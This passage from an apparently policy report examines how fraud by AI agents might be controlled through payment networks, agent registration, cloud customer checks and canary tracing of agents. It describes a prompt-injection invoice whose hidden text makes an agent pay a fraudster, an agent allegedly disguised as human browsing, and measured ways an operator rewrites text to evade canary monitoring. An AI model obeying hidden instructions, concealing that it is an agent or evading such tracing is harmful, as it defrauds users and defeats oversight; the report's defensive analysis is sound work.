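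This displacement could cancel out the rule's net benefit. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so a £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. Frontier adds £18 million to that for scams that victims had not yet reported. If the rule also caused the whole £39 million rise in international fraud, the result is between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier still thinks the net benefit is probably positive, because fraud would likely have grown without the rule. The rule cost at most 77p for each pound of reduction in covered fraud. Pol's figure of $100 for every dollar recovered measures something different, but the contrast suggests that stopping a payment is far better than trying to recover it. British banks recovered only 16% of the money in reimbursable claims after it was sent.

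Banks argue that they should not be the only ones to pay. In UK Finance's data, 66% of APP cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text message. UK Finance's members have an interest in sharing the cost, but the idea has some support. In a trial, information from banks helped a large online platform detect 30% more fraudulent advertisements. The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) sets December 2026 as the date for a formal consultation on the rules. RUSI notes that it is also unclear whether the current rules cover a payment made by a deceived AI agent.

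### Exchanges, stablecoins and illicit marketplaces

Payments to cryptocurrency exchanges are another gap in the British rule. A scammer may persuade a victim to buy cryptocurrency in her own name and then send it to him. Her bank sees only a transfer to an account she owns, and the exchange may be the last regulated company to handle the money before he gets it. Frontier estimates that scam payments to exchanges rose from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. The growth started well before October 2024, so scammers switching to exchanges because of the rule can explain only part of it.

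An exchange can check its customers and delay withdrawals much as a bank does. A stablecoin issuer such as Tether, whose token is the most widely used, can freeze its tokens in a particular wallet, wherever the owner lives and even if the owner never passed an identity check. In November 2023 Tether froze about $225 million that American investigators had linked to scams run from South-East Asia. But the issuer has to learn which wallet to freeze before the owner exchanges the tokens for something else.

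Criminals have depended heavily on Tether. PYMNTS's *Elliptic Data Leads to the Shutdown* (2025) summarises research by Elliptic, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, on two marketplaces that operated on the messaging service Telegram. Merchants there sold scammers nearly everything they needed, from victims' personal data to money laundering. The marketplaces took deposits from merchants and held buyers' money until the merchants delivered, so that criminals who had never met could trust each other. Huione Guarantee, linked to a Cambodian group, handled over $27 billion from 2021, and Xinbi Guarantee handled $8.4 billion. Nearly all of this money was in Tether's token.

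This bears out Denton's expectation that stablecoin issuers would become hubs. The $225 million freeze equals less than 1% of what passed through Huione Guarantee. The comparison only indicates scale, because some of that money may not have come from crime and some may have passed through the marketplace more than once.

Both marketplaces lost their Telegram channels in May 2025. Many of Huione Guarantee's merchants moved to Tudou Guarantee, a similar Telegram marketplace in which Huione had bought a stake. Some merchants must have lost business and deposits, but they could keep using the same messaging service and stablecoin. Closing a marketplace therefore has some of the same weakness as suspending a domain, because users can move to a replacement, although a new marketplace takes longer to win customers' trust. Telegram and Tether, the stablecoin's issuer, were harder to replace, and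 either could have acted again when the merchants reappeared.

### Customers that banks would rather not have

A bank may face a large fine if it misses a money launderer, but it loses only a few pounds in fees if it turns away a small honest customer. It can therefore make sense for the bank to close the accounts of a whole class of customers instead of examining each one, a practice known as de-risking. In 2013 Barclays, responding to the legal risk of the whole money-transfer trade, moved to close the accounts of many companies in it. One was Dahabshiil, through which Somalis abroad sent money to families who had few other ways to receive it.

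Reimbursement creates a similar incentive, because a receiving bank now pays half the cost when its customer turns out to be a mule. Young people and recent immigrants could resemble mules because they often have short banking histories and irregular incomes. Small payment firms have the strongest reason to be cautious. At one firm in Frontier's sample, the annual cost of reimbursement rose by an amount equal to 2.6% of revenue.

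So far, there is little sign of widespread exclusion in Britain. Frontier found that the extra checks fell mainly on risky payments, not on people opening accounts, and saw limited evidence of serious harm to consumers or businesses. But it could not measure the harm to people who had trouble getting banking services, and its data covered only the first year.

De-risking can also defeat the purpose of the rules. A family that can no longer use a licensed money-transfer company may send cash through a friend or an unlicensed dealer, and then no bank will see or report the payment.

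## Can payments made by AI agents be controlled at the payment network?

Banks' fraud controls assume that the customer is a person. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports that two industry leaders raised this problem at a banking conference in June 2026. Card networks now offer agents their own credentials, so a shop or bank can recognise a particular agent and refuse it without refusing its owner. This gives payment companies a new way to control agents, but mainly those whose developers want shops to recognise them.

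### One purchase by a registered agent

Suppose a woman asks a shopping agent to buy running shoes for no more than $120. Visa's scheme for such purchases is the Trusted Agent Protocol, and Mastercard's is Agent Pay. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) adds a signed record of what the user allowed. The steps below combine all three, though a real purchase may use only some of them.

1. Registration. The agent's developer applies to the card network. Mastercard verifies each agent before letting it transact, and Visa's *Security and Trust* describes a "Know Your Agent" process for vetting the companies behind them. The developer keeps a private cryptographic key, and the network publishes a matching public key in a directory. The agent signs messages with the private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one.
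2. Card details. The network replaces the woman's card number with a token that only this agent can use. She approves its use with a fingerprint or face scan.
3. Permission. Under AP2 she signs a "mandate". If she is present at the checkout, it covers the exact items and price. If she wants the agent to buy later without her, she sets conditions in advance, such as a budget, a type of product or a time limit, as PayPal explains on its developer blog.
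4. Browsing. The agent signs its requests to the shop's website and labels them as browsing. Each signature covers one domain and one page, so nobody can reuse it elsewhere.
5. Checkout. The agent changes the label to paying. If the woman has agreed, it can also give the shop her email address, phone number or loyalty number.
6. Authorisation. The shop's payment company sends the payment to the card network and her bank. A second AP2 mandate tells them that an agent is involved and whether she was present. The bank then approves or refuses the payment, as it would any other.

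A shop can leave signature checks to a company such as Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites and worked with both card networks. Lohe and Allen list Cloudflare's checks in *Securing agentic commerce*. Cloudflare confirms that the request carries a signature, finds the public key, and checks that the signature has not expired (in their example, it lasts an hour). It rejects any request that repeats a one-time code, because the request could be a copy of an earlier one. It then checks the label and verifies the signature itself.

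A shop can turn away agents in general, and a bank can decline the payment. The network can refuse to register an agent, or it can remove the agent's key from the directory. Either step would stop the agent at every shop that checks keys, so the directory is the closest thing to a chokepoint in these schemes. Removing a key might not take effect immediately, because Cloudflare stores keys it has already fetched.

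### What a valid signature leaves open

Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) is meant to let a shop check whether an agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a specific user, and whether that user told it to buy. These checks don't cover the shop itself, so if the running shoes come from one of the fake shops, its owner can accept a valid signature, take the money and send nothing. He may also receive the woman's email address and phone number. It is still up to his acquiring bank to detect the fraud.

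A signature also can't show that the agent is doing what its user wants. An agent that has read misleading instructions on a web page still signs with its genuine key. The mandate limits the damage. If it allows up to $120 for shoes, it rules out a $900 laptop but still permits a worthless pair of shoes for $119. AP2 also lets the parties use the mandates as evidence in a dispute, which should help the woman if the agent bought something she never allowed.

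The largest gap is agents that never register. Such an agent can type a card number into a normal checkout page, and the payment then appears to the network as an ordinary online sale. PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes the statement "only registered agents can transact" from product documentation for Agent Pay, but this is true only of payments that use Mastercard's agent tokens.

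In September 2026, six banks listed this practice among the risks of agent shopping, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). They were NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB. They plan to discuss proposals with policymakers, including a duty to disclose when an agent takes part in a transaction.

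Such a duty would mostly bind companies that a regulator can find, and even some of those may resist it. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser "disguises AI activity as human browsing." Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to protect its advertising sales, according to the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. An undeclared agent may therefore belong to a thief or to an ordinary shopper using software from a company in a commercial dispute with the shop.

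### Paying without an application

x402 is a way for software to pay over the web, usually in stablecoins, without a card or a merchant account. The American cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase developed it and named it after the web's little-used code for "payment required". Suppose an agent asks a server for some company data. The server replies with a price and the address of a wallet. The agent signs a payment from its own wallet and repeats the request, and the server sends the data once it has confirmed the payment, often with the help of another company.

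a16z crypto's *The missing infrastructure for AI agents*, by an investment firm with a stake in this field, explains why sellers might want such a system. A payment processor has trouble judging the risk of a business that consists of a server and a price list. With stablecoins, a developer can start charging without signing a merchant agreement. The table compares the checks.

| Question | Card schemes for agents | x402 |
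|---|---|---|
| Who is the seller? | The acquiring bank screens the seller | The seller only has to supply a wallet address |
| Which agent is paying? | The network registers the agent and publishes its key | The agent only needs a funded wallet |
| What did the user allow? | A signed mandate can show this | Nothing by default, but AP2 can add a mandate |
| Who can stop the payment? | The shop, the network and either bank | The seller, any company that confirms payments for it, and the stablecoin issuer |
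| Can the buyer get the money back? | The buyer can ask for a chargeback | Only if the seller agrees to return it |
| Who checks the seller's cash-out? | The seller's bank | An exchange, unless the seller spends the stablecoins directly |

x402 removes the merchant account, which was the hardest thing for spam shops to replace. In the earlier invented example, closing a merchant account cost the operator $8,500. A new wallet costs almost nothing and takes seconds to create, so freezing the old one costs him only what it contains. If he earns $500 a day and empties the wallet daily, he loses at most $500.

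However, this matters less for consumer fraud than it might seem, because x402 is mainly used to sell services to software. Someone buying a handbag still expects to pay by card. An operator is more likely to misuse x402 as a buyer, by having agents pay for data, web browsing or computing without giving a name to a bank. The seller could still ask for a name, and a cloud company that verified its customers would learn the operator's identity however he paid.

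Little genuine trade goes through x402 so far. a16z crypto puts it at roughly $1.6 million a month, whereas Bloomberg had reported $24 million using data from x402.org. The lower figure excludes artificial activity such as wash trading, in which people send money back and forth between their own wallets to make a service look busy.

The filtering removed about 93% of the reported total. The firm does not explain how it identified artificial payments, which requires some judgement. A strict filter may discard a developer's genuine repeat purchases from one supplier, while a loose one may keep payments that someone has passed through several of their own wallets. But the firm invests in the field and would benefit from a large number, which makes its low estimate more believable.

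Even $24 million a month would be small compared with existing criminal use of stablecoins. The Telegram marketplace Huione Guarantee averaged more than $500 million a month. Its merchants did not need a system designed for agents because they could send each other stablecoins directly. x402 could still grow quickly, since Stripe, Cloudflare and Google have added it to their platforms.

### Denton's controls and the undeclared agent

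Denton would divide the financial system into two tiers, leaving people's own use of money alone and restricting what agents can do with it. He suggests five controls. The table shows how well each would work against an operator who uses an account in a person's name and does not disclose that an agent is making the payments.

| Control | If the operator declares the agent | If he does not |
|---|---|---|
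| Registration of wallets that agents control | Gives investigators a person to contact | Nothing happens unless somebody discovers the agent, though he could then face a penalty for not registering |
| Managed access to payment interfaces, the connections that programs use | The provider can restrict or cut off the connection | Affects him only if he needs such a connection, and an agent may be able to use the ordinary website |
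| Limits on purpose and value | Cap the loss from a mistake or a hijacking | Only the limits for human customers apply |
| Escalation of unusual payments | Staff review payments that don't fit the agent's task | Staff may still notice payments that are odd for any customer |
| Emergency refusal | The bank can quickly stop one agent or a whole class of them | The bank has to identify the account first, or stop people's payments too |

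Escalation is the most robust control because it depends on the payment rather than on who or what made it. But it would not help much with the fake shops, because the operator's outgoing payments are for servers, domains and advertising, which look normal for a small online business.

The two tiers also give operators a reason not to declare their agents. If a bank let a declared agent spend £100 a day and a person £10,000, an operator who declared the agent would give up £9,900 of daily spending. An honest user might accept that in return for protection against mistakes, but a thief using stolen money has little use for the protection, and tighter limits on declared agents give him more reason to hide his.

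One way to control these payments is to reward operators who register their agents. Lohe and Allen say that Cloudflare plans a setting that will let registered agents through a website's defences against automated traffic. An operator who wants agents to place thousands of orders with stolen cards would then have to register the agents or get past those defences. Registration would create a record, and the website might refuse any order from an unregistered agent. But an operator who makes only a few payments can make them by hand, without an agent.

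Banks can also try to detect undeclared agents, but this means inspecting behaviour again, and the signs are ambiguous. In *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud*, Daly (2026) quotes the payments executive Lev Brodsky, who gives the example of a purchase made at 3 a.m. from a cloud server. A bank's software may treat this as an automated attack, although it is routine for an agent running an errand for its owner.

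Software that detects undeclared agents could also flag many honest people. In a hypothetical case, a bank receives 100,000 logins, 500 of them from undeclared agents. Its software detects 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people, so it catches 450 agents and inconveniences 995 human customers. Most of the 450 agents probably act for honest customers too, so the bank still has to find out which of them, if any, are being used for a crime.

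Denton's controls are better suited to an agent that spends money itself and exceeds its user's instructions. They would also constrain the self-sustaining agents that Qu and colleagues describe, as long as those agents had to pay their bills through regulated companies.

### Refusals and pilots in late 2026

Large American firms have adopted a blunter policy than any of Denton's. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab all said in one week in October that outside agents could not move customers' money. Authorised services can still read account balances. Schwab was blocking Muse, an assistant Meta launched in September, dozens of times a week.

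According to PYMNTS's *Banks Crack Down on Unauthorized AI Agents Operating Inside Customer Accounts* (2026), major banks are also detecting and removing outside agents that take actions in customer accounts, so they can recognise at least some agents they haven't authorised. But the number of blocked attempts doesn't measure how many agents got through, and a widely used product from a large company is probably easier to spot than a program that a criminal has adapted.

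The banks have concerns besides fraud. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) describes a warning by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo that agents could automatically move idle cash to accounts paying better interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them about $47 billion a year, close to half their combined earnings.

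Bank of America says its restriction will last while it works out who is liable for payments that an AI system authorises. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, so the safety argument has some independent support. But JPMorgan, which warned of "rogue agents", and Schwab are also building their own AI tools, so they have another reason to keep out rivals' agents. The banks' refusals are therefore not good evidence of how much harm those agents cause.

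Daly describes two other projects that have tested how to give trusted agents access. In one, a live pilot by Visa and the business-payment companies BILL and Billtrust, agents pay invoices that the buyer has approved. Billtrust uses Visa's protocol to recognise the agent, and BILL then completes the payment.

The other pilot involved Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, and the South Korean card company Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed euros in a Frankfurt account and could request currency exchanges. An AI agent at Kinexys checked the Hyundai Card agent's identity and compared each request with a mandate that Hyundai Card had signed. The Kinexys agent could then carry out the trade, send it to a person for review, or refuse it.

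The companies have completed the first phase, which shows that the method can work between two institutions that already know each other. It did not involve the bank's usual problem of judging a stranger. Daly gives no figures on fraud prevented or payments wrongly refused, and mentions no attempt by an impostor to get through. Later phases will let one agent deal with several others.

A third project aims to make registration work across companies. Gordon (2026), in *‘Know your agent’*, reports that Ant International, Mastercard and Visa began work in September on a way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise each other's trusted agents. They are using a platform convened by Singapore's central bank. If the project succeeds, the other networks could block an agent that one has banned, but only if they agree to share bans as well as approvals. The companies had announced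 the collaboration but no results.

### An invoice with hidden text

RUSI's commentary uses a hypothetical invoice to show how agents complicate the law on stolen payments. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. In an attack called prompt injection, a fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent follows them. The owner has not approved the payment or seen the invoice.

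Suppose the invoice was for £900. British rules give the business two ways to get the money back, both written for human decisions. Under the Payment Services Regulations 2017, a bank must promptly refund a payment that its customer did not authorise. But customers can consent in advance without approving each payment, so the bank can argue that the owner authorised this one by allowing the agent to pay invoices of this size.

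The owner can reply that permission to pay a supplier's invoice does not cover sending the money to a thief. If he told the agent to pay only existing suppliers at bank details he had already verified, the payment plainly went beyond his permission. His case is weaker if he let the agent choose whom to pay. RUSI points out that the rules don't specify which kind of permission customers give when they set up an agent.

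The other route is the compulsory reimbursement for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, which covers businesses this small. But the rules define an APP scam as one in which a fraudster manages to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into paying, and here the fraudster manipulated software. The owner could reasonably argue that the agent was only his tool, so deceiving it amounted to deceiving him, just as someone can defraud a company by tricking its bookkeeper. The rules don't settle whether that argument is correct.

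The business could therefore lose both claims. Its bank might treat the payment as authorised because the owner set up the agent, and then deny that it was an APP scam because nobody deceived the owner.

A narrow mandate would remove much of this uncertainty. If the owner had signed a list of approved suppliers and account numbers, the bank could check the payment against the list and refuse it. If the bank paid anyway, the owner would have clear evidence that he had not consented. But a signed mandate for any invoice below £1,000 would help the bank, because the fraudulent payment would fall within it.

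### Who bears the loss, and who then checks

Which of these readings applies also affects who has a reason to prevent further invoice fraud. If the £900 payment counts as unauthorised, the business's own bank refunds all of it. That bank would want agents to have narrow mandates, or might refuse to deal with them at all. If the payment is an APP scam, the sending and receiving banks each pay £450, leaving aside any excess, so the receiving bank also has a reason to look for accounts that collect stolen money. If it is neither, the business loses £900. The business cannot inspect the thief's account and can protect itself only by choosing its agent and the agent's permissions more carefully.

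Frontier Economics' findings suggest that making receiving banks pay a share of reimbursement makes a difference, since the firms that had received the most scam money improved the most once they had to pay. There is no comparable evidence for payments by AI agents.

American banks are shifting losses from AI agents' payments to customers. The CBA, a trade association of consumer banks, warns that the legal limit on a consumer's liability for unauthorised transactions may not apply when the consumer gave an agent the card or password. *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Citi wrote a similar position into its online terms in November 2026. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) explains that Citi will treat anything an outside agent does with a customer's access as the customer's own act, even if someone has hacked the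 agent. PNC and Citizens have made similar changes, and Wells Fargo's were due to take effect on 24 November.

Such terms may make customers more careful about which agents they trust. They also give the bank less financial reason to distinguish a hijacked agent from one working properly, because the customer pays either way. The bank can still block all outside agents, which is cheaper than judging each one but shuts out legitimate ones. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are examining whether banks are unfairly making customers liable, so these terms may not last.

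None of these arrangements clearly makes the agent's developer pay, although the developer is best placed to stop the agent from obeying hidden text. Denton notes that legal scholars have considered product liability for developers, and also holding the user or the hosting platform responsible. A developer who had to repay the £900 would have more reason to test the agent against invoices containing hidden text. That would protect the owner, but the fraudster could send the same invoice to a business with a weaker agent.

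Registering agents would not expose the fraudster either, because the agent that pays him belongs to his victim and may be properly registered. His only link to the payment system is the account that receives the £900, which he may have opened under a false name or borrowed from a money mule. If the payment counts as unauthorised, the victim's bank pays the refund, so the bank that received the money has less reason to look for him.

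## Can access to rented computing and AI models be policed?

Card networks can register agents that pay for things. The fake-shop operator's agents may never make a payment, but they have to run somewhere. Unless he runs an open-weight model on his own computer, some company can refuse him service. Most existing law on computing power, however, is aimed at customers that train large models.

### Training a model and running one

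A model learns from data during training. Running the finished model, called inference, means giving it a prompt and getting an answer.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre chip, might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. One chip would need almost 800 years to reach the EU's figure, and a thousand would need more than nine months. A cloud company would probably notice a customer who rented a thousand of its best chips for that long.

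Running a model takes far less computing than training one. As a rule of thumb, a model performs two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it reads or writes. A model with 9 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ operations for a million tokens, or about two billionths of the EU threshold. That is enough text for thousands of replies to customers asking about their parcels, and to the cloud company the work looks like any other small job.

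*Beyond Training* compares the EU threshold with an American one, since revoked, and with British benchmarks, and finds that none of them imposes duties on those who only run a model. It also describes how a developer could stay under a threshold by training a smaller model and letting it work longer on each answer. In its hypothetical example, this might cut the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁴. Most people who misuse agents have no need to do this, because a limit on training does not apply to someone who downloads a finished model.

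### The case for checks at cloud companies

In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to run KYC checks on AI developers. Heim and colleagues extended the argument in 2024. *Beyond Training* summarises the four roles they saw for these companies: securing AI systems, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules. A cloud company could record who rented a thousand chips, check that the job matched the customer's description, and cut the customer off if it didn't. Customers who rent that many chips are few and easy to identify, and they commit to renting for months.

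*Beyond Training* argues that the same duties could in principle cover running models as well as training them, because the same companies often provide the computing for both. But it says nobody has worked out how to apply those duties when requests are small, very numerous and often generated by other programs.

Some of the four roles are harder than others. A company checks identity once per account, so the cost doesn't rise with the number of requests. Recording which account rented which machine is routine, since the company has to send a bill. Verification is much harder. A company that rents out a server with one graphics chip cannot tell, without inspecting what the server is running, whether the chip is serving a school's pupils or a fake shop's customers.

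The paper also rates 20 ways to govern AI models in use, and finds that commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. This is limited evidence that models can be policed, because the ratings measure whether the technology exists and assume a cooperative company and a user of low or medium skill. None of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are also largely one researcher's judgement. A second person rated seven of the 20 and gave the same rating to five.

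### The American proposal of January 2024

In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a know-your-customer (KYC) rule for cloud companies. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, justified the rule by noting that similar requirements help companies in other industries recognise risks such as fraud and theft. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces the text as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

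The rule would have covered American companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software of their choice, including through free trials and small virtual servers. It would probably not have covered a model provider that sells only its own model's answers, because the customer can't install anything.

The companies would have had two main duties. The first was to identify foreign customers, including any foreigner who controlled a customer or owned at least 25% of it. Before opening an account, a company had to collect and verify:

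- the customer's name and address
- the means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account, with dates and times

It had to keep these records for at least two years after the account closed or was last used. Foreign resellers had to run the same checks. If a cloud company knew that a reseller had failed to fix a problem, it had 30 days to end the relationship.

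The second duty was to report to the department. Each company would certify its checks every year and state how many foreign accounts it had not verified. It would also have 15 days to report any deal that could let a foreign customer train a large model useful for cyberattacks, identifying the customer and estimating the size and dates of the training run. It would not have to report a customer who only ran such a model.

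The fake-shop operator would therefore never have appeared in a training report. But if he was foreign, the company would have had to check his identity even for the cheapest server he rented. If he was American, it could have stopped checking once it had established that.

A company could also be exempted from the identity checks if it ran an approved programme against abuse. The programme had to detect and respond to warning signs, such as suspicious identity papers or unusual activity. Cooperation with the police and other cloud companies counted in the company's favour. An exempt company still had to report AI training.

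The department could have gone further and banned or restricted accounts held by a particular foreigner or by people in a particular country, but cloud companies would have had 180 days to comply. The attack on the Mexican government lasted about seven weeks, so such an order would have taken effect too late to interrupt it. It might have worked better against a reseller that served criminals for years.

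*Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, objected that the government had not presented clear evidence of why the rule was needed or how it would work. That criticism was fair, since banks have performed such checks for decades and it is still unclear how much crime they deter. ITIF also warned that foreign customers might lose trust in American cloud companies. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) describes most of the trade body's members, which include hosting and cloud companies, as small or medium-sized. A written programme and yearly certification would have been a heavier burden for them than for Amazon.

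The KYC proposal appears to be dormant, neither finalised nor formally withdrawn. The department closed its consultation on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers* still lists the proposal as "processing consultation", and AGORA's copy from March 2025 describes it as not finalised. One of the two executive orders behind it has since been revoked. The department did withdraw a different draft in March 2026, but that one concerned exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

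### Customer checks through chip exports

The customer checks that did take effect came through export controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began to consider licences for selling certain older AI chips to China. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the licence conditions include know-your-customer procedures. They also bar the buyer from remotely serving customers based in Russia, Iran, North Korea and several other countries.

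A much broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It was meant to narrow a gap that the law firm Wiley describes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The bureau had decided in 2009 that renting out computing over the internet was not an export, so a Chinese company could rent, in a third country, chips that it would have needed a licence to import.

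The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires exporters to get a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that will supply a large amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters and data centres must also investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. The rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

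Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

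An H100 scores just under 16,000 on this measure, so the threshold equals roughly 750 H100s. The bureau says it wants to control computing that can train or run advanced models, and a company that runs a model for millions of users might well need that much. Someone running a few agents on one chip uses less than a seven-hundredth of the threshold. The rule also depends on where the customer's company is based, so it doesn't affect a fraudster in London or Lagos.

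Recent prosecutions show how people get around customer checks even when the goods are large and expensive. In one case, American prosecutors allege that four people ordered AI chips for China through a Florida company called Janford Realtor, which had no legitimate role in the chip industry. In another, the exporter allegedly received about $1 million from a Chinese company that appeared nowhere on the shipping documents. Both schemes left signs that a careful supplier or bank could have noticed, but a front company that rents one small server leaves far fewer.

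Congress may extend these powers. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. The bill would amend the export law to cover remote access, but only where foreign use poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

### Accounts at the model provider

Model providers can refuse customers without a new law. Anthropic banned the accounts behind the Chinese espionage campaign after it found them. A ban's effect depends on how soon the offender can get another account.

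In the invented scheme that earns $500 a day, a ban costs the operator about $41 if a new account costs $20 and takes an hour to open. That is closer to the cost of losing a domain ($4.50) than of losing a merchant account ($8,500). If the provider took two days to verify new customers, the ban would cost him $1,020. Both figures assume he can't switch to another provider. If he keeps a spare account with one, he may lose only a few minutes.

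Providers have made some accounts harder to replace. In 2025 OpenAI began requiring organisations to provide a government identity document to use some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. An offender who loses a verified account must find another person's document, which takes longer than getting another email address.

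Regional limits differ because they exclude people who may have done nothing wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China and some other countries to companies elsewhere that are more than half owned from those countries. The Chinese espionage group was using Claude that same month. A regional limit can keep out a company that has to sign contracts in its own name, but it is less effective against spies, who routinely lie about who they are.

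### Tracing an agent to its account

A provider can ban only the accounts it knows about. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to get from an attack that a victim has noticed to the account behind it. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, plants a signal in something the agent will read. The agent passes the signal to its model, so a trace of it ends up in the provider's logs. The authors call this signal a canary. The method has four steps:

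1. Planting. If the agent answers messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the canary there.
2. Request. The authority notes when the agent read the canary, and asks each participating provider to search the few moments around that time.
3. Search. The provider checks every session that was active then and ranks the matches. The authority doesn't see other customers' text.
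4. Response. The provider reviews the matches. It can warn the customer, suspend the account or pass information to investigators through the proper legal process.

The simplest canary is a random reference code in a message. In the tests, the search found every code that reached the model. But ordinary software may strip or summarise a page before it reaches the model, and a hostile operator can destroy the code by rewording incoming text.

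For hostile operators, the method therefore uses properties that survive rewording, such as a caller's mood or the purpose of a web page. One property, such as an angry caller, isn't enough to identify a session, so the authority secretly picks several from a long list and the provider looks for sessions that contain most of them. The table gives results for five properties, where a match required at least three in conversations and at least four elsewhere.

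| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after rewriting by someone who knows the list | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents that collect web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Agents in conversation | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Agents that attack test websites | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The conversation row matters most for fraud, and detection is weakest there. An operator who knew the list escaped about four times in five. Using more properties helps. With nine, the same kind of rewriting lowered detection only from 100% to 84.7%. It also doubled the length of messages and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them, which would make it harder for a scammer to keep track of what a victim had said. In separate runs, the attacking agent could break into 39% of test websites without rewriting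 and 17% with it.

An operator could also discard anything that looked like a possible canary. But at one strict setting, the conversational agent would have had to ignore 84% of ordinary conversations to avoid every match, and few scams could keep working after losing that many.

Even a low error rate would produce many false matches. Suppose 100,000 sessions are active at a large provider during the search, and one belongs to the scammer. At the 1.5% error rate for conversations, the search would wrongly match about 1,500 innocent sessions. The strict setting, with an error rate of 0.2%, would still wrongly match about 200, and it finds only 79% of marked sessions. Repeating the test would reduce false matches. If errors were independent, three rounds at the looser setting would leave less than one innocent match on average and still find about 90% of scammers who didn't try to hide. But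 errors probably aren't independent, because a long and varied conversation is likely to match more than once. A single match is a reason for staff to review an account, but weak grounds for closing it automatically.

The tests were also easier than real use would be. The conversations were synthetic, and the marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to find. The error rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions. The method also depends on honest providers that keep logs and answer requests. An authority that doesn't know which of 30 providers an offender is using has to ask all of them.

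If an attacker uses a stolen API key, even a correct match identifies only the company he stole it from. The provider can still cancel the key and warn its owner.

### Models that need no provider

Chocron and colleagues exclude operators who run a model on their own machines, but their experiment shows how little equipment this can take. Their attacking agent used Qwen 3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters, on a single graphics card with 96 gigabytes of memory, and they expect a smaller card would do. The agent broke into the test websites in 46% of attempts when nothing interfered with it, which shows that a small free model can plan and carry out an attack of several steps. The 46% rate is a poor guide to real targets, because the researchers built the websites themselves and adjusted the difficulty so that the agent would succeed only some of the time.

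Memory largely determines what hardware a model needs. At the usual two bytes per parameter, a model of this size takes up 18 gigabytes. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 4.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming card. A model a hundred times larger, compressed the same way, would take up about 450 gigabytes and need at least five of the researchers' cards. Few fraudsters own that much equipment, but it is a tiny order for a company that rents out computing.

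An operator who uses a large open-weight model may therefore still need to rent computing from an outside company, but many companies can supply it. Synergy Research Group estimated that Amazon, Microsoft and Google took a little over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025, counting all cloud services and not only graphics chips. Their share makes them important to anyone who needs thousands of chips, but the rest of the market can easily supply an operator who needs five. The minimum cut for that operator includes all the smaller companies, because any one of them could supply him if the three largest refused.

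Many people who use open-weight models pay companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI for online access instead of running the models themselves. These companies can close customers' accounts, so operators of open-weight models are completely beyond control only when they use their own hardware.

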